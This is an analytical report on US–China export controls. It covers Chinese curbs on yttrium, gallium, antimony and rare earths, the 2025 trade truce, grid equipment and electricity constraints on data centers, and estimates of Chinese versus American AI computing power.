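The gap between prices inside and outside China is the best measure of how well an export control works, because it shows how hard it is to get the material out. Yttrium oxide cost $270 a kilogram in Europe when it cost about $7 in China, according to Jacobs in *The world is running out of yttrium*. In June 2026, American buyers paid about twice the Chinese price for antimony. Stewart (2026), in *Graphite (Natural)*, found no sign of a squeeze on graphite supplies, since China exported 6% more graphite in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier.

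China sent 17 tons of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months after April 2025, down from 333 tons in the eight months before, according to a Reuters report published in The Telegraph India, *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*. Two North American coatings makers had to pause production. Prices rose another 60% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the shortages had not yet reduced output of chips or jet engines.

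US officials nonetheless suspected that China was targeting chipmakers. "Our thesis is that it is precisely the semi industry being targeted," one told Reuters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers still suffering from rare earth shortages, says report*. Chinese exporters must name the final user when they apply for a license, so Chinese officials can withhold supplies from particular industries. The shortages are consistent with deliberate targeting, but they also hurt aerospace companies, and slow license processing could have caused some of the delays.

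China has been similarly selective with magnets. It exported a record amount in the first half of 2026 while limiting sales to the United States and, since January, to Japan (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). American buyers received 512 metric tons in August, 20% less than in July (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). China's total exports are therefore a poor guide to whether American factories can get the magnets they need.

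### Rerouting and stockpiles

China's ban on gallium sales to the United States was in force for most of 2025, yet American imports rose from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms. Producers outside China made only about 9,000 kilograms of new gallium that year, so at least about 16,000 kilograms of the imports must have come from recycling, existing stocks or originally from China. USGS does not break down these sources, but Chinese metal resold through other countries probably accounts for some of it.

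American buyers partly switched from germanium metal to germanium dioxide in 2025. Imports of the metal fell by two-thirds, but imports of the dioxide rose by more than half. Combined imports fell by a quarter, from 32,000 to 24,000 kilograms of germanium. Tolcin thinks importers bought more dioxide mainly because they feared tariffs on Canada, so it was partly luck that the dioxide made up for some of the lost metal.

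American imports of antimony oxide rose from 24,000 to 39,000 tons despite China's ban (Klochko 2026, *Antimony*). High prices also brought new supply. According to Crux Investor, the commodity analysts CRU and Fastmarkets attribute most of the later fall in price to lower demand and new processing capacity in Southeast Asia. Most of that fall came before China suspended the ban.

Yttrium has been harder to reroute because traders fear that Beijing would punish countries that pass it on to American buyers. Many companies instead drew on their stocks, which are unevenly distributed. One trader's inventory fell from 200 tons to 5. Industry estimates of the total stock outside China in late 2025 ranged from one month's consumption to twelve. Because companies were drawing on stocks, the lack of factory closures in early 2026 does not mean that the shortage was harmless.

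### The bargain of late 2025

Trump responded to the October rules by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on critical software exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. He and Chinese leader Xi Jinping then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October rules. China also suspended the December 2024 ban until November 27, 2026. The truce also included tariff cuts and Chinese purchases of American soybeans.

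The Affiliates Rule had been in effect for six weeks when BIS suspended it. The suspension let unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies such as Huawei and SMIC go back to buying goods that did not otherwise need a license. In its Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that exporters would file 245 fewer license applications over the year as a result. That number understates the rule's reach, since under the rule many sellers would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply for a license, and every exporter would have to find out who owns its foreign customers.

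China promised to issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. A general license lets an exporter make repeated shipments without applying for each one. The American government said this would in effect end the April controls. But Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, notes that those controls stayed in force and that China gave general licenses only to selected exporters. The yttrium shortage that followed suggests that the American government overstated what the licenses would do.

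### Where the controls stand in December 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on September 24, 2026 that the two governments would extend the truce by two months, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. BIS then published a rule on November 9 that keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended through January 10, 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS neither withdrew nor revised the Affiliates Rule. BIS also put off considering public comments on the original version. Unless BIS acts again, the full rule will automatically take effect again when the suspension ends.

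| Measure | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licensing of gallium and germanium, August 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, December 2024 | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
| Stricter Chinese reviews of graphite sales to the US, December 2024 | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on exports to US military users, December 2024 | In force |
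| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force, with some general licenses |
| Chinese rules of October 2025, including those on foreign-made goods | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| American Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organization, told VOA that China had suspended only the restrictions specific to the United States and had kept its licensing system. That system looks permanent. In August 2026, the state newspaper China Daily described a move toward managing mineral exports more comprehensively across the whole supply chain, in *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced*.

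Each government accuses the other of breaking the truce. In early November, Bessent urged China to carry out its promises "fully and immediately," and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, named rare earths among them. China's Commerce Ministry said that the new American limits on renting chips violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. In late November, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Xi and Trump are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, giving them another chance to settle the matter before the January deadlines.

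### How long it takes to replace Chinese supply

A stockpile is the quickest protection, but the American one is small. The government's plan for fiscal 2025 allowed it to buy up to 450 tons of neodymium magnet material, less than the United States imported from China in August 2026. The plan also allowed for 700 tons of antimony, less than ten days of American consumption at the 2024 rate. The Trump administration has since planned a larger reserve of critical minerals modeled on the country's oil reserve. Filling the reserve during a shortage would take material away from factories that need it.

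Price supports reduce the risk that Chinese producers will cut prices until a new refinery closes, but they don't make the refinery any quicker to build. In July 2025, the Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for its neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet material. The market price of the oxide averaged $69 that year, leaving a gap of $41 a kilogram for the government to cover.

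The refineries are coming slowly. MP Materials planned to begin commissioning a plant for separating heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium and terbium, in mid-2026. The Serra Verde mine in Brazil hopes to increase its output of them by the end of 2027, according to S&P Global. Yttrium would remain scarce even if the MP plant worked perfectly. It makes up only about 0.12% of the rare earths in the company's ore:

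**51,000 tons × 0.12% ≈ 61 tons of yttrium a year**

The United States consumed about 300 tons in 2025, and its largest mine could supply about a fifth of that. The rest would have to come from other ores, many of which are mined in China or Burma. Analysts expect MP's total output to fall slightly in 2026, to 48,000 tons, and that of China Northern, the world's largest producer, to rise from 95,000 to 103,000, according to S&P Global (2026). In November Trump said the United States would match China's production of rare earths within ten months. To do that, American mines would have to produce five times as much as in 2025.

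New magnet supply will take longer still. The International Energy Agency estimates that announced projects outside China would meet well below 20% of demand outside China even in 2035, according to Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026). Three American companies have each announced magnet factories of 10,000 tons a year, but these announcements don't guarantee a supply of the refined metal the factories would need.

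Chinese gallium looks easier to replace. Plants in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine have an estimated 100,000 kilograms of unused annual capacity, about five times American consumption. Most of them stopped producing years ago because they could not compete with China on price, and some may be expensive to restart. The American government has so far spent modestly on domestic production, including a $29.9 million award for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste. One company began mining antimony in Montana in 2025, and another started building a mine in Idaho with a conditional award of $80 million.

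Supply agreements among allies can spread the cost. Australia has mines, Japan has decades of experience with magnets, and both joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative, which aims to move chip supply chains away from China. But Australia's largest producer, Lynas, expects to make only about 16,000 tons of rare-earth oxides in 2026. Allies can use the agreements to fund refineries and promise them customers, but they won't get much refined yttrium this way until those refineries are running.

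In July 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop granting most exceptions to a ban on Chinese minerals in weapons from January 1, 2027. Bloomberg reported in December that officials had since privately told contractors they would still grant exceptions in urgent cases, because suppliers said they could not otherwise deliver missiles and engines. A supply-chain adviser told Bloomberg that rebuilding depleted stockpiles was "currently impossible" without any Chinese material.

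### What the minerals threat has won for China

In 2025, the United States issued the Affiliates Rule and suspended it within six weeks, after facing Chinese controls that could have disrupted factories worldwide. In July, it had also lifted its restrictions on chip design software as part of a deal to restart mineral shipments. Washington now has reason to expect that a broad new control will do more than reduce American exporters' sales. It may also hurt carmakers and jet-engine companies that have no connection to AI.

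How strongly China retaliates seems to depend on the control, though. Trump kept Blackwell chips off the Chinese market throughout the truce. In November 2026, the United States restricted chip rentals days before a summit with Xi, and China responded with a warning and then extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The Affiliates Rule affected thousands of companies in many industries, which may be why China fought it harder. Beijing may also be waiting until January. Tariffs were also at stake in both years, so it is hard to tell how much either government conceded over minerals or chips.

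On a contrary view, China's threat to restrict minerals weakens with each use, because customers look for other suppliers and keep them after the crisis ends. Mint's *Why firms may not reverse their costly supply-chain moves* cites research finding that the 2018 and 2019 tariffs made American companies 82% more likely to end a relationship with a Chinese supplier, and that they took three years on average to find a new one elsewhere in Asia. That research covered trade in general, where other countries could often make the same goods. Among critical minerals, this pattern best fits antimony, for which high prices brought in new processors within about a year.

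For yttrium and heavy rare earths, the threat has hardly weakened, because the refineries that could replace China's have not yet been built. In October 2026, eighteen months after the licensing began, Japanese officials and trading executives warned that a shortage of yttrium could disrupt chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). They asked Washington to help persuade Beijing to ease its controls. The United States also wants Japan to tighten its controls on chipmaking equipment, and Japanese toolmakers that need yttrium have strong reason to fear China's response.

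## Electricity as a limit on computing power

China and the United States do not sell each other electricity, so neither can withhold it as China withholds minerals. Either could still withhold the equipment that generates electricity and delivers it to data centers, but so far neither has openly done so to slow the other's AI industry, though China's suspended rules of October 2025 covered some battery materials. The United States has begun to restrict which foreign equipment its own companies may buy.

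### Who supplies the equipment

A turbine in a power station drives a generator. Transformers raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near the data center. Switchgear then distributes the power and cuts it off if there is a fault, and batteries keep the servers running through short outages.

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. If their governments blocked sales to China, it would have little effect on Chinese data centers, because China gets most of its electricity from coal, hydropower, wind and solar, and its own companies make the equipment for all four.

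The United States depends more on China, mainly for batteries. China supplied half of American lithium-ion battery imports by value in the year to June 2026, according to the consulting firm Rystad Energy, cited in UA.News' *Rystad* (2026). South Korea supplied 15% and Japan 13%, and Rystad thinks no other country could replace the Chinese volumes. China's share was 3% for transformers and under 1% for high-voltage circuit breakers. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University puts the share at up to 30% for certain kinds of transformers and switchgear, in Rzeczpospolita's *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*. Both figures may be right, since Rystad counted all transformers.

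Transformers are already scarce, so losing even a few would hurt. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that American supply of power transformers is about 15% short of demand in 2026. Rzeczpospolita reports that data center operators turned to Chinese manufacturers to get the largest units sooner. Hitachi Energy flew two transformers, each weighing more than 80 tons, from Poland to Chicago for one data center. American manufacturers cannot easily expand, partly because only one domestic company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel for transformer cores, according to The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

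Some AI companies generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection. They still need many of the same scarce parts, especially turbines, according to *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* by the American research institute RAND. RAND estimates that disruptions to the supply of generating equipment could reduce available capacity by 7% to 31% by 2030. That range comes from illustrative scenarios and does not predict the effect of a Chinese embargo.

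### The American order on grid equipment

On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment, citing the growth of AI and data centers among his reasons. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), covers transformers, inverters, turbines, large batteries and backup power for critical infrastructure.

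The order does not ban any of this equipment outright. The energy secretary must first find that a supplier is under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity" and that the purchase carries an undue risk, such as sabotage or a cutoff of supplies. The order does not name China, but it covers countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The secretary can also order utilities to disconnect or remove equipment already installed.

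The Energy Department has until December 24 to write the detailed rules. If it defines "covered entity" broadly, the rules could also reach South Korean and Mexican factories that use Chinese parts. Industry groups support securing the grid, but they say judging equipment by its origin instead of its function threatens investment (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times cited a January study in which the Energy Department found no evidence of malicious communication equipment in about 30 Chinese inverters (Chi, 2026, *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs*).

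That finding does not cover the risk that China might stop supplying equipment. But an import ban would stop the supply sooner, and a strict one would at first affect American data centers much as a Chinese export ban would.

### The two power systems

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity from 2026 through 2030. One gigawatt could run about 6,900 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, not counting the power used for cooling. In 2025 China added more than eight times as much capacity as the United States, according to the commentator Heffernan in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

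The table's data center figures come mainly from a Financial Times report summarized in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). S&P Global made the American forecast for 2030. Chinese prices are converted at seven yuan to the dollar.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | 4.4 trillion kWh |
| Data centers in operation | 24 GW | 56 GW |
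| Expected growth | About 50 GW more under construction or announced | 152 GW in total by 2030 |
| Price per kWh | 5 cents in Ulanqab, 11 cents in Beijing | 8 to 9 cents on average for industry |
| Time to build a data center | 12–18 months in Ulanqab | 18–24 months |

Ulanqab is a city in Inner Mongolia, a region with 117 gigawatts of wind power and about 130 gigawatts of mostly coal-fired plants. Companies have committed to building about 15 gigawatts of data centers there. The cold climate reduces the need for cooling, and some projects can connect a power plant directly to a data center, which avoids some limits of the national grid.

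China also has much more spare generating capacity than the United States. Energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that China's reserve margin, its generating capacity beyond peak demand, had never fallen below 80% to 100%. American regional grids typically have a margin of about 15%. China's usable margin is smaller if Fishman's figure counts wind and solar plants at full output, but the difference is still large.

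The planned data centers would strain the US power system much more than China's. If China finished all 50 additional gigawatts and ran every data center at full power all year, they would use about 6% of the electricity it generated in 2025. In the United States, 152 gigawatts of data centers running at full power all year would use about 30% of that year's generation. Both shares are upper limits, because data centers do not run at full power all the time.

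The American difficulty is mostly the time it takes to expand the grid, and a data center can be ready long before its power supply. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. In the spring of 2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Some now wait four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's DRI research institute.

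### Local opposition in the United States

On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures concerning data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of industrial projects. Overall, 77% of voters opposed data center development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

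FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Ohio, which has more than 250 data centers, approved 21 restrictions. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Opponents complained about water use, air pollution and, above all, electricity bills.

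The evidence on whether growing demand raises electricity bills is mixed. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide published by Epoch AI, cites a finding that growing demand was associated with lower average prices at the state level. Higher demand can lower prices by letting a utility spread the fixed cost of its lines over more sales. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centers.

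The votes have not yet had much effect on computing power. More than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. A developer rejected by one town can often build in another. A statewide ban would be much harder to avoid, and the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium.

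### Trading electricity for chip quality

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. Each Huawei chip is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, but the whole system is faster than Nvidia's, as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) show in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Spreading the chips over so many racks requires 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back and add to the system's power use.

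| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Quadrillion 16-bit operations per second | 300 | 180 |
| Power drawn | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per quadrillion operations per second | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW |

The power figures come from a reader's comment on IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* (2025), but they are consistent with more reliable sources. They imply that Huawei's system needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 for the same amount of computing, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the same ratio. Patel and colleagues now estimate it at 2.5.

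To match one CloudMatrix, a company would need 1.67 Nvidia racks, which would draw about 242 kilowatts. At Ulanqab's price of 5.1 cents, the extra electricity for Huawei's system costs:

**(559 − 242) kW × 8,760 hours × $0.051 ≈ $142,000 a year**

At Beijing's price it would cost about $318,000. Cooling would add to both figures.

The hardware costs far more than the extra electricity. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei's CloudMatrix cost about $8.2 million and Nvidia's rack about $3 million. A year's extra electricity in Ulanqab costs less than 2% of the price of Huawei's system. For equal computing power, a buyer pays about $3.2 million more for Huawei's hardware than for Nvidia's, enough to pay for 22 years of the extra electricity.

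Low electricity prices also offset part of the inefficiency. A CloudMatrix running all year in Ulanqab uses about $250,000 worth of electricity. Nvidia racks with the same computing power would use about $180,000 worth at an American price of 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Beijing encourages data centers to use Chinese chips by offering cheaper electricity, cheaper water and lower taxes to those that do.

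These calculations use theoretical peak speeds, and Huawei's chips fall further short of their peak in practice than Nvidia's do. If a CloudMatrix did only half the useful work implied by its specifications, a company would need twice as many systems and twice as much electricity, so electricity would still be a small share of the cost. Nvidia's newer chips are more efficient than those in the example, but the extra electricity cost of running a CloudMatrix cannot exceed its total electricity bill, which is about 3% of its price per year.

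China can therefore run inefficient chips, and keep old or smuggled ones in use after an American operator would have replaced them to free up power. But extra electricity is of no use without chips to run on it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire estimates that even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the company could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027. Together they would draw about 2.8 gigawatts, roughly 1% of the generating capacity that China plans to add in one year.

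### Could power hold back the United States first?

Unlike Chinese companies, American companies can buy the best chips, but they may not have enough electricity to run them all. OpenAI warns that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if its "electron gap" with China persists. An American power shortage would narrow the country's lead over China in usable computing power even if China got no more chips.

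There are signs of such a shortage. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centers planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation because of a lack of power equipment. A Johns Hopkins study led by Dvorkin found that supplies of transformers and other grid equipment could fall well behind demand in 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (reported in Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Heffernan writes that Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

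Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably find the power, because companies that can pay for AI chips can also pay a lot for electricity. At 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, one Nvidia rack uses about $108,000 of electricity a year. If the price tripled, the extra $216,000 a year would be 7% of what the rack cost. Companies can also build their own gas plants, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. If data centers cut their use when demand peaks, giving up 0.25% of their yearly energy, the grid could free up 76 gigawatts for them.

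Money does less to relieve a shortage of equipment. A data center company can outbid a local utility for a transformer, but that doesn't increase the country's supply, and the utility's customers face higher bills or less reliable power. That could strengthen the local opposition that companies already face. Shutting down data centers at peak times is also technically difficult, or operators would already be doing it.

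The clearest evidence that power had become a tighter limit than chip supply would be a growing stock of AI chips that American companies had bought but lacked the electricity to run. Sites with power connections would also become more expensive, while chips would become easier to get as buyers postponed orders. Companies would send more of their chips to countries with spare electricity. Delayed projects are weaker evidence, because a developer may blame the grid for a project that lacked money or customers.

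By late 2026 the evidence still suggested that the supply of chips limited computing power more than electricity did. Nvidia and the memory makers still could not meet demand, which would be unlikely if most buyers lacked the power to run new chips. Power shortages were already delaying particular sites, though, and power could become the main limit by 2028 if chip production grows faster than the supply of transformers and turbines.

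## How much computing power each side has and why

As long as chips are scarcer than electricity, a country's computing power depends mainly on how many chips it can get and how good they are. Neither government publishes a full count. Researchers have estimated how many chips Huawei and Nvidia make in a year and how many China has accumulated. Estimates of China's position range from 1% to 14%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

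### New chips from Huawei and Nvidia

In December 2025, just after Trump announced the H200 sales, McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's output for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization. For each year, he multiplied the number of chips by their total processing performance (TPP). He took the performance figures from the companies' roadmaps. He estimated Nvidia's chip quantities by starting from a statement by its chief executive and assuming 50% growth a year. For Huawei, he used a median case at the top of the published estimates and a high case with twice as many chips.

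Epoch AI made its September 2026 estimate differently, by working out how many chips Huawei could equip with memory from each of its sources.

| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | about 2% | about 4% | under 4% |
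| Later forecast | 1% in 2027 | 2% in 2027 | about 1% in 2028, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI counts an Ascend 950 as about half an H100 and a 910C as about three-quarters of one, so Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips average almost four H100-equivalents each and total 23 million. Huawei's share reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

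It would be easy to read Epoch AI's two figures as a forecast that Huawei will fall from 4% of Nvidia's output to 1%. But the 4% includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory, and the 1% leaves all of those out. Counting only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's share would rise from about 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. Epoch AI breaks that gap into Nvidia's advantage in usable memory and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory:

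**2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times Huawei's output**

**2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times Huawei's output**

As China produces more memory, Huawei is therefore held back less by memory supply and more by the weakness of its chips. The 1% figure is closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because Huawei could keep making chips with slower memory, though its roadmap through 2029 shows no plan to.

Both comparisons leave out other chip designers. McGuire calculates that Google's chips would add about a third to Nvidia's 2025 total, and that chips from Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, would add about an eighth to Huawei's. Both comparisons also rely on advertised speeds. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, so the real gap is probably wider. The gap is narrower when measured by memory speed, where Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, with only Chinese HBM, would reach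 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### What China has accumulated

China also has computing power that it has bought, smuggled or rented, which annual output figures leave out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI estimated total sales of the leading chips and divided them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The Chinese share covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and excludes smuggled and rented ones.

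ChinaTalk included all of these in its April 2026 estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of a world total of 20 million. Its figures can be used in the computing-power identity, which describes a single year but also works for a stock if legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production are summed over several years and rentals are counted at their current level.

| H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
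|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Rented chips abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Domestic production | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Total | 1.7 million | 2.8 million | 4.8 million |

The 5% and 14% figures are compatible. ChinaTalk's legal imports plus Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million, or just under 6% of the world total. This is close to Epoch AI's share, as expected, since ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch AI. Chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers add 200,000. Smuggled chips bring the total inside China to 1.8 million, or 9%, and rentals account for the rest of the 14%. Epoch AI reached a similar figure for chips inside China using customs records, estimating in October 2026 that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up there, compared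 with 72% in the United States.

ChinaTalk gives its overall range with 90% confidence, but the range runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. All four are unlikely to be low at once. If their errors were unrelated, a 90% range would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents in the table but would count as 1.8 million if chips were compared by memory speed. Memory speed is important for running models, so China is better supplied for that work than the table's totals suggest.

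ChinaTalk also estimated China's stock from demand, again reaching 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It calculated that Chinese AI services keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. It assumed that chips assigned to this work are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. It added 128,000 for training, then divided the sum by 20%, its guess at the share of all China's chips in use at any moment.

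This agreement is weaker support than it looks. Using 10% instead of 20% would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million. The method also seems to allow for idle chips twice, first with the 55% and again with the 20%. Dividing only the running chips, including an average of 34,000 for training, by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

A reader of ChinaTalk's supply estimate pointed out a more useful check. Chinese officials said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If they counted 16-bit operations, that is the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

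China's stock has grown since then. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that rented chips would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 24% of China's total, by the end of 2026, which implies a total of about 4.2 million. But Nvidia alone is adding 23 million to the world's stock this year, so China's share, including rentals, would fall from about 14% to under 10%. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so China has to expand quickly just to keep its share.

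A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much one company can use for one model. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. China's supply is spread across many more owners and kinds of chip than America's. Huawei's large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

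### Why Huawei's market share is misleading

Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and to take the largest share of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). A company's share can grow because its competitors have left, so Huawei's gains don't necessarily show that the controls have failed, as is sometimes claimed. Suppose Chinese buyers get 50 units of computing power from Nvidia and 50 from Huawei. If Washington then blocks Nvidia and Huawei raises its output to 60, Huawei's share rises from 50% to 100%, while China's supply falls by 40%.

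Market shares based on revenue also leave out rented chips and most smuggled ones, and a company's share rises when it raises prices, as Huawei has. They measure Nvidia's losses in China well, but are a poor guide to how much computing power China has gained.

### What lifting each control would add

The table shows estimates of what China would gain if the United States and its allies lifted one control and kept the others. Most of the figures are rough calculations from numbers that researchers produced for other purposes.

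| Control lifted | Added H100-equivalents | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales, at the volume BIS approved | 880,000, once | 3 to 9 months | Quantity from license records; delay is a guess |
| Limits on rental | 1.8 million during 2027 | Weeks to months | One forecast, with wide uncertainty |
| Limits on memory | 0.5 to 1.9 million a year | 6 to 18 months | Guesswork based on SMIC's capacity |
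| Limits on chipmaking tools | Little before 2028, then up to four times as much per wafer | 2 to 4 years | Guesswork |

The first row shows what would happen if Nvidia and AMD delivered the H200s that BIS has already approved. The chips would match Huawei's entire output for 2026. Tencent's 150,000 would have more than half the computing power of xAI's original Colossus data center, which McGuire estimates at about 275,000 H200s. McGuire also found that selling China 3 million H200s in one year would give it more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Beijing would have to allow the imports, and Nvidia would have to get enough memory to make the chips.

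Rental could grow fastest, because the data centers already exist or are under construction. The 1.8 million is IFP's forecast of growth for 2027. It was made in October, before the new limits on rental took effect, so it probably shows roughly how much rental would grow without them. The limits could also reduce the million that Chinese companies already rent, so they could affect more computing power than the table shows.

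How much Huawei would gain from more memory depends on how many dies SMIC could supply. CSIS's figures imply that SMIC's whole 7-nanometer capacity could make about 3.6 million 910Cs a year. That equals 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 1.9 million more than Huawei's output in 2026. If Huawei's AI chips got only half of SMIC's capacity, the gain would be about 0.5 million H100-equivalents. The memory for the larger increase would cost around $5 billion at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes. Because foreign suppliers are sold out, that memory would have to come from other customers' orders. Huawei could also put fast memory on chips that now have slow memory, which would make them much better at running models without raising the total in H100-equivalents.

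Unrestricted sales of chipmaking tools to China would take the longest to increase its computing power but could increase it the most. IFP says the tool controls are why Huawei and other Chinese companies cannot make AI chips at scale. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's best process. A factory with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines also produces about twice the share of working chips. Together, these advantages would give roughly four times the computing power per wafer. But a Chinese factory would have to wait for the machines, install them and learn to use them. China could get older machines running sooner, but the extra dies would add little computing power while memory is in short supply.

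The rows cannot be added together. A company that could buy H200s would rent fewer chips abroad, so lifting both controls would add less than the sum of the two figures. Lifting the limits on memory and tools together could add more than the sum, because a shortage of either would limit the gain from having more of the other.

### Has less computing power meant weaker AI?

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the difference in chips might suggest. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, the best Chinese models were an average of seven months behind the best American ones between 2023 and 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

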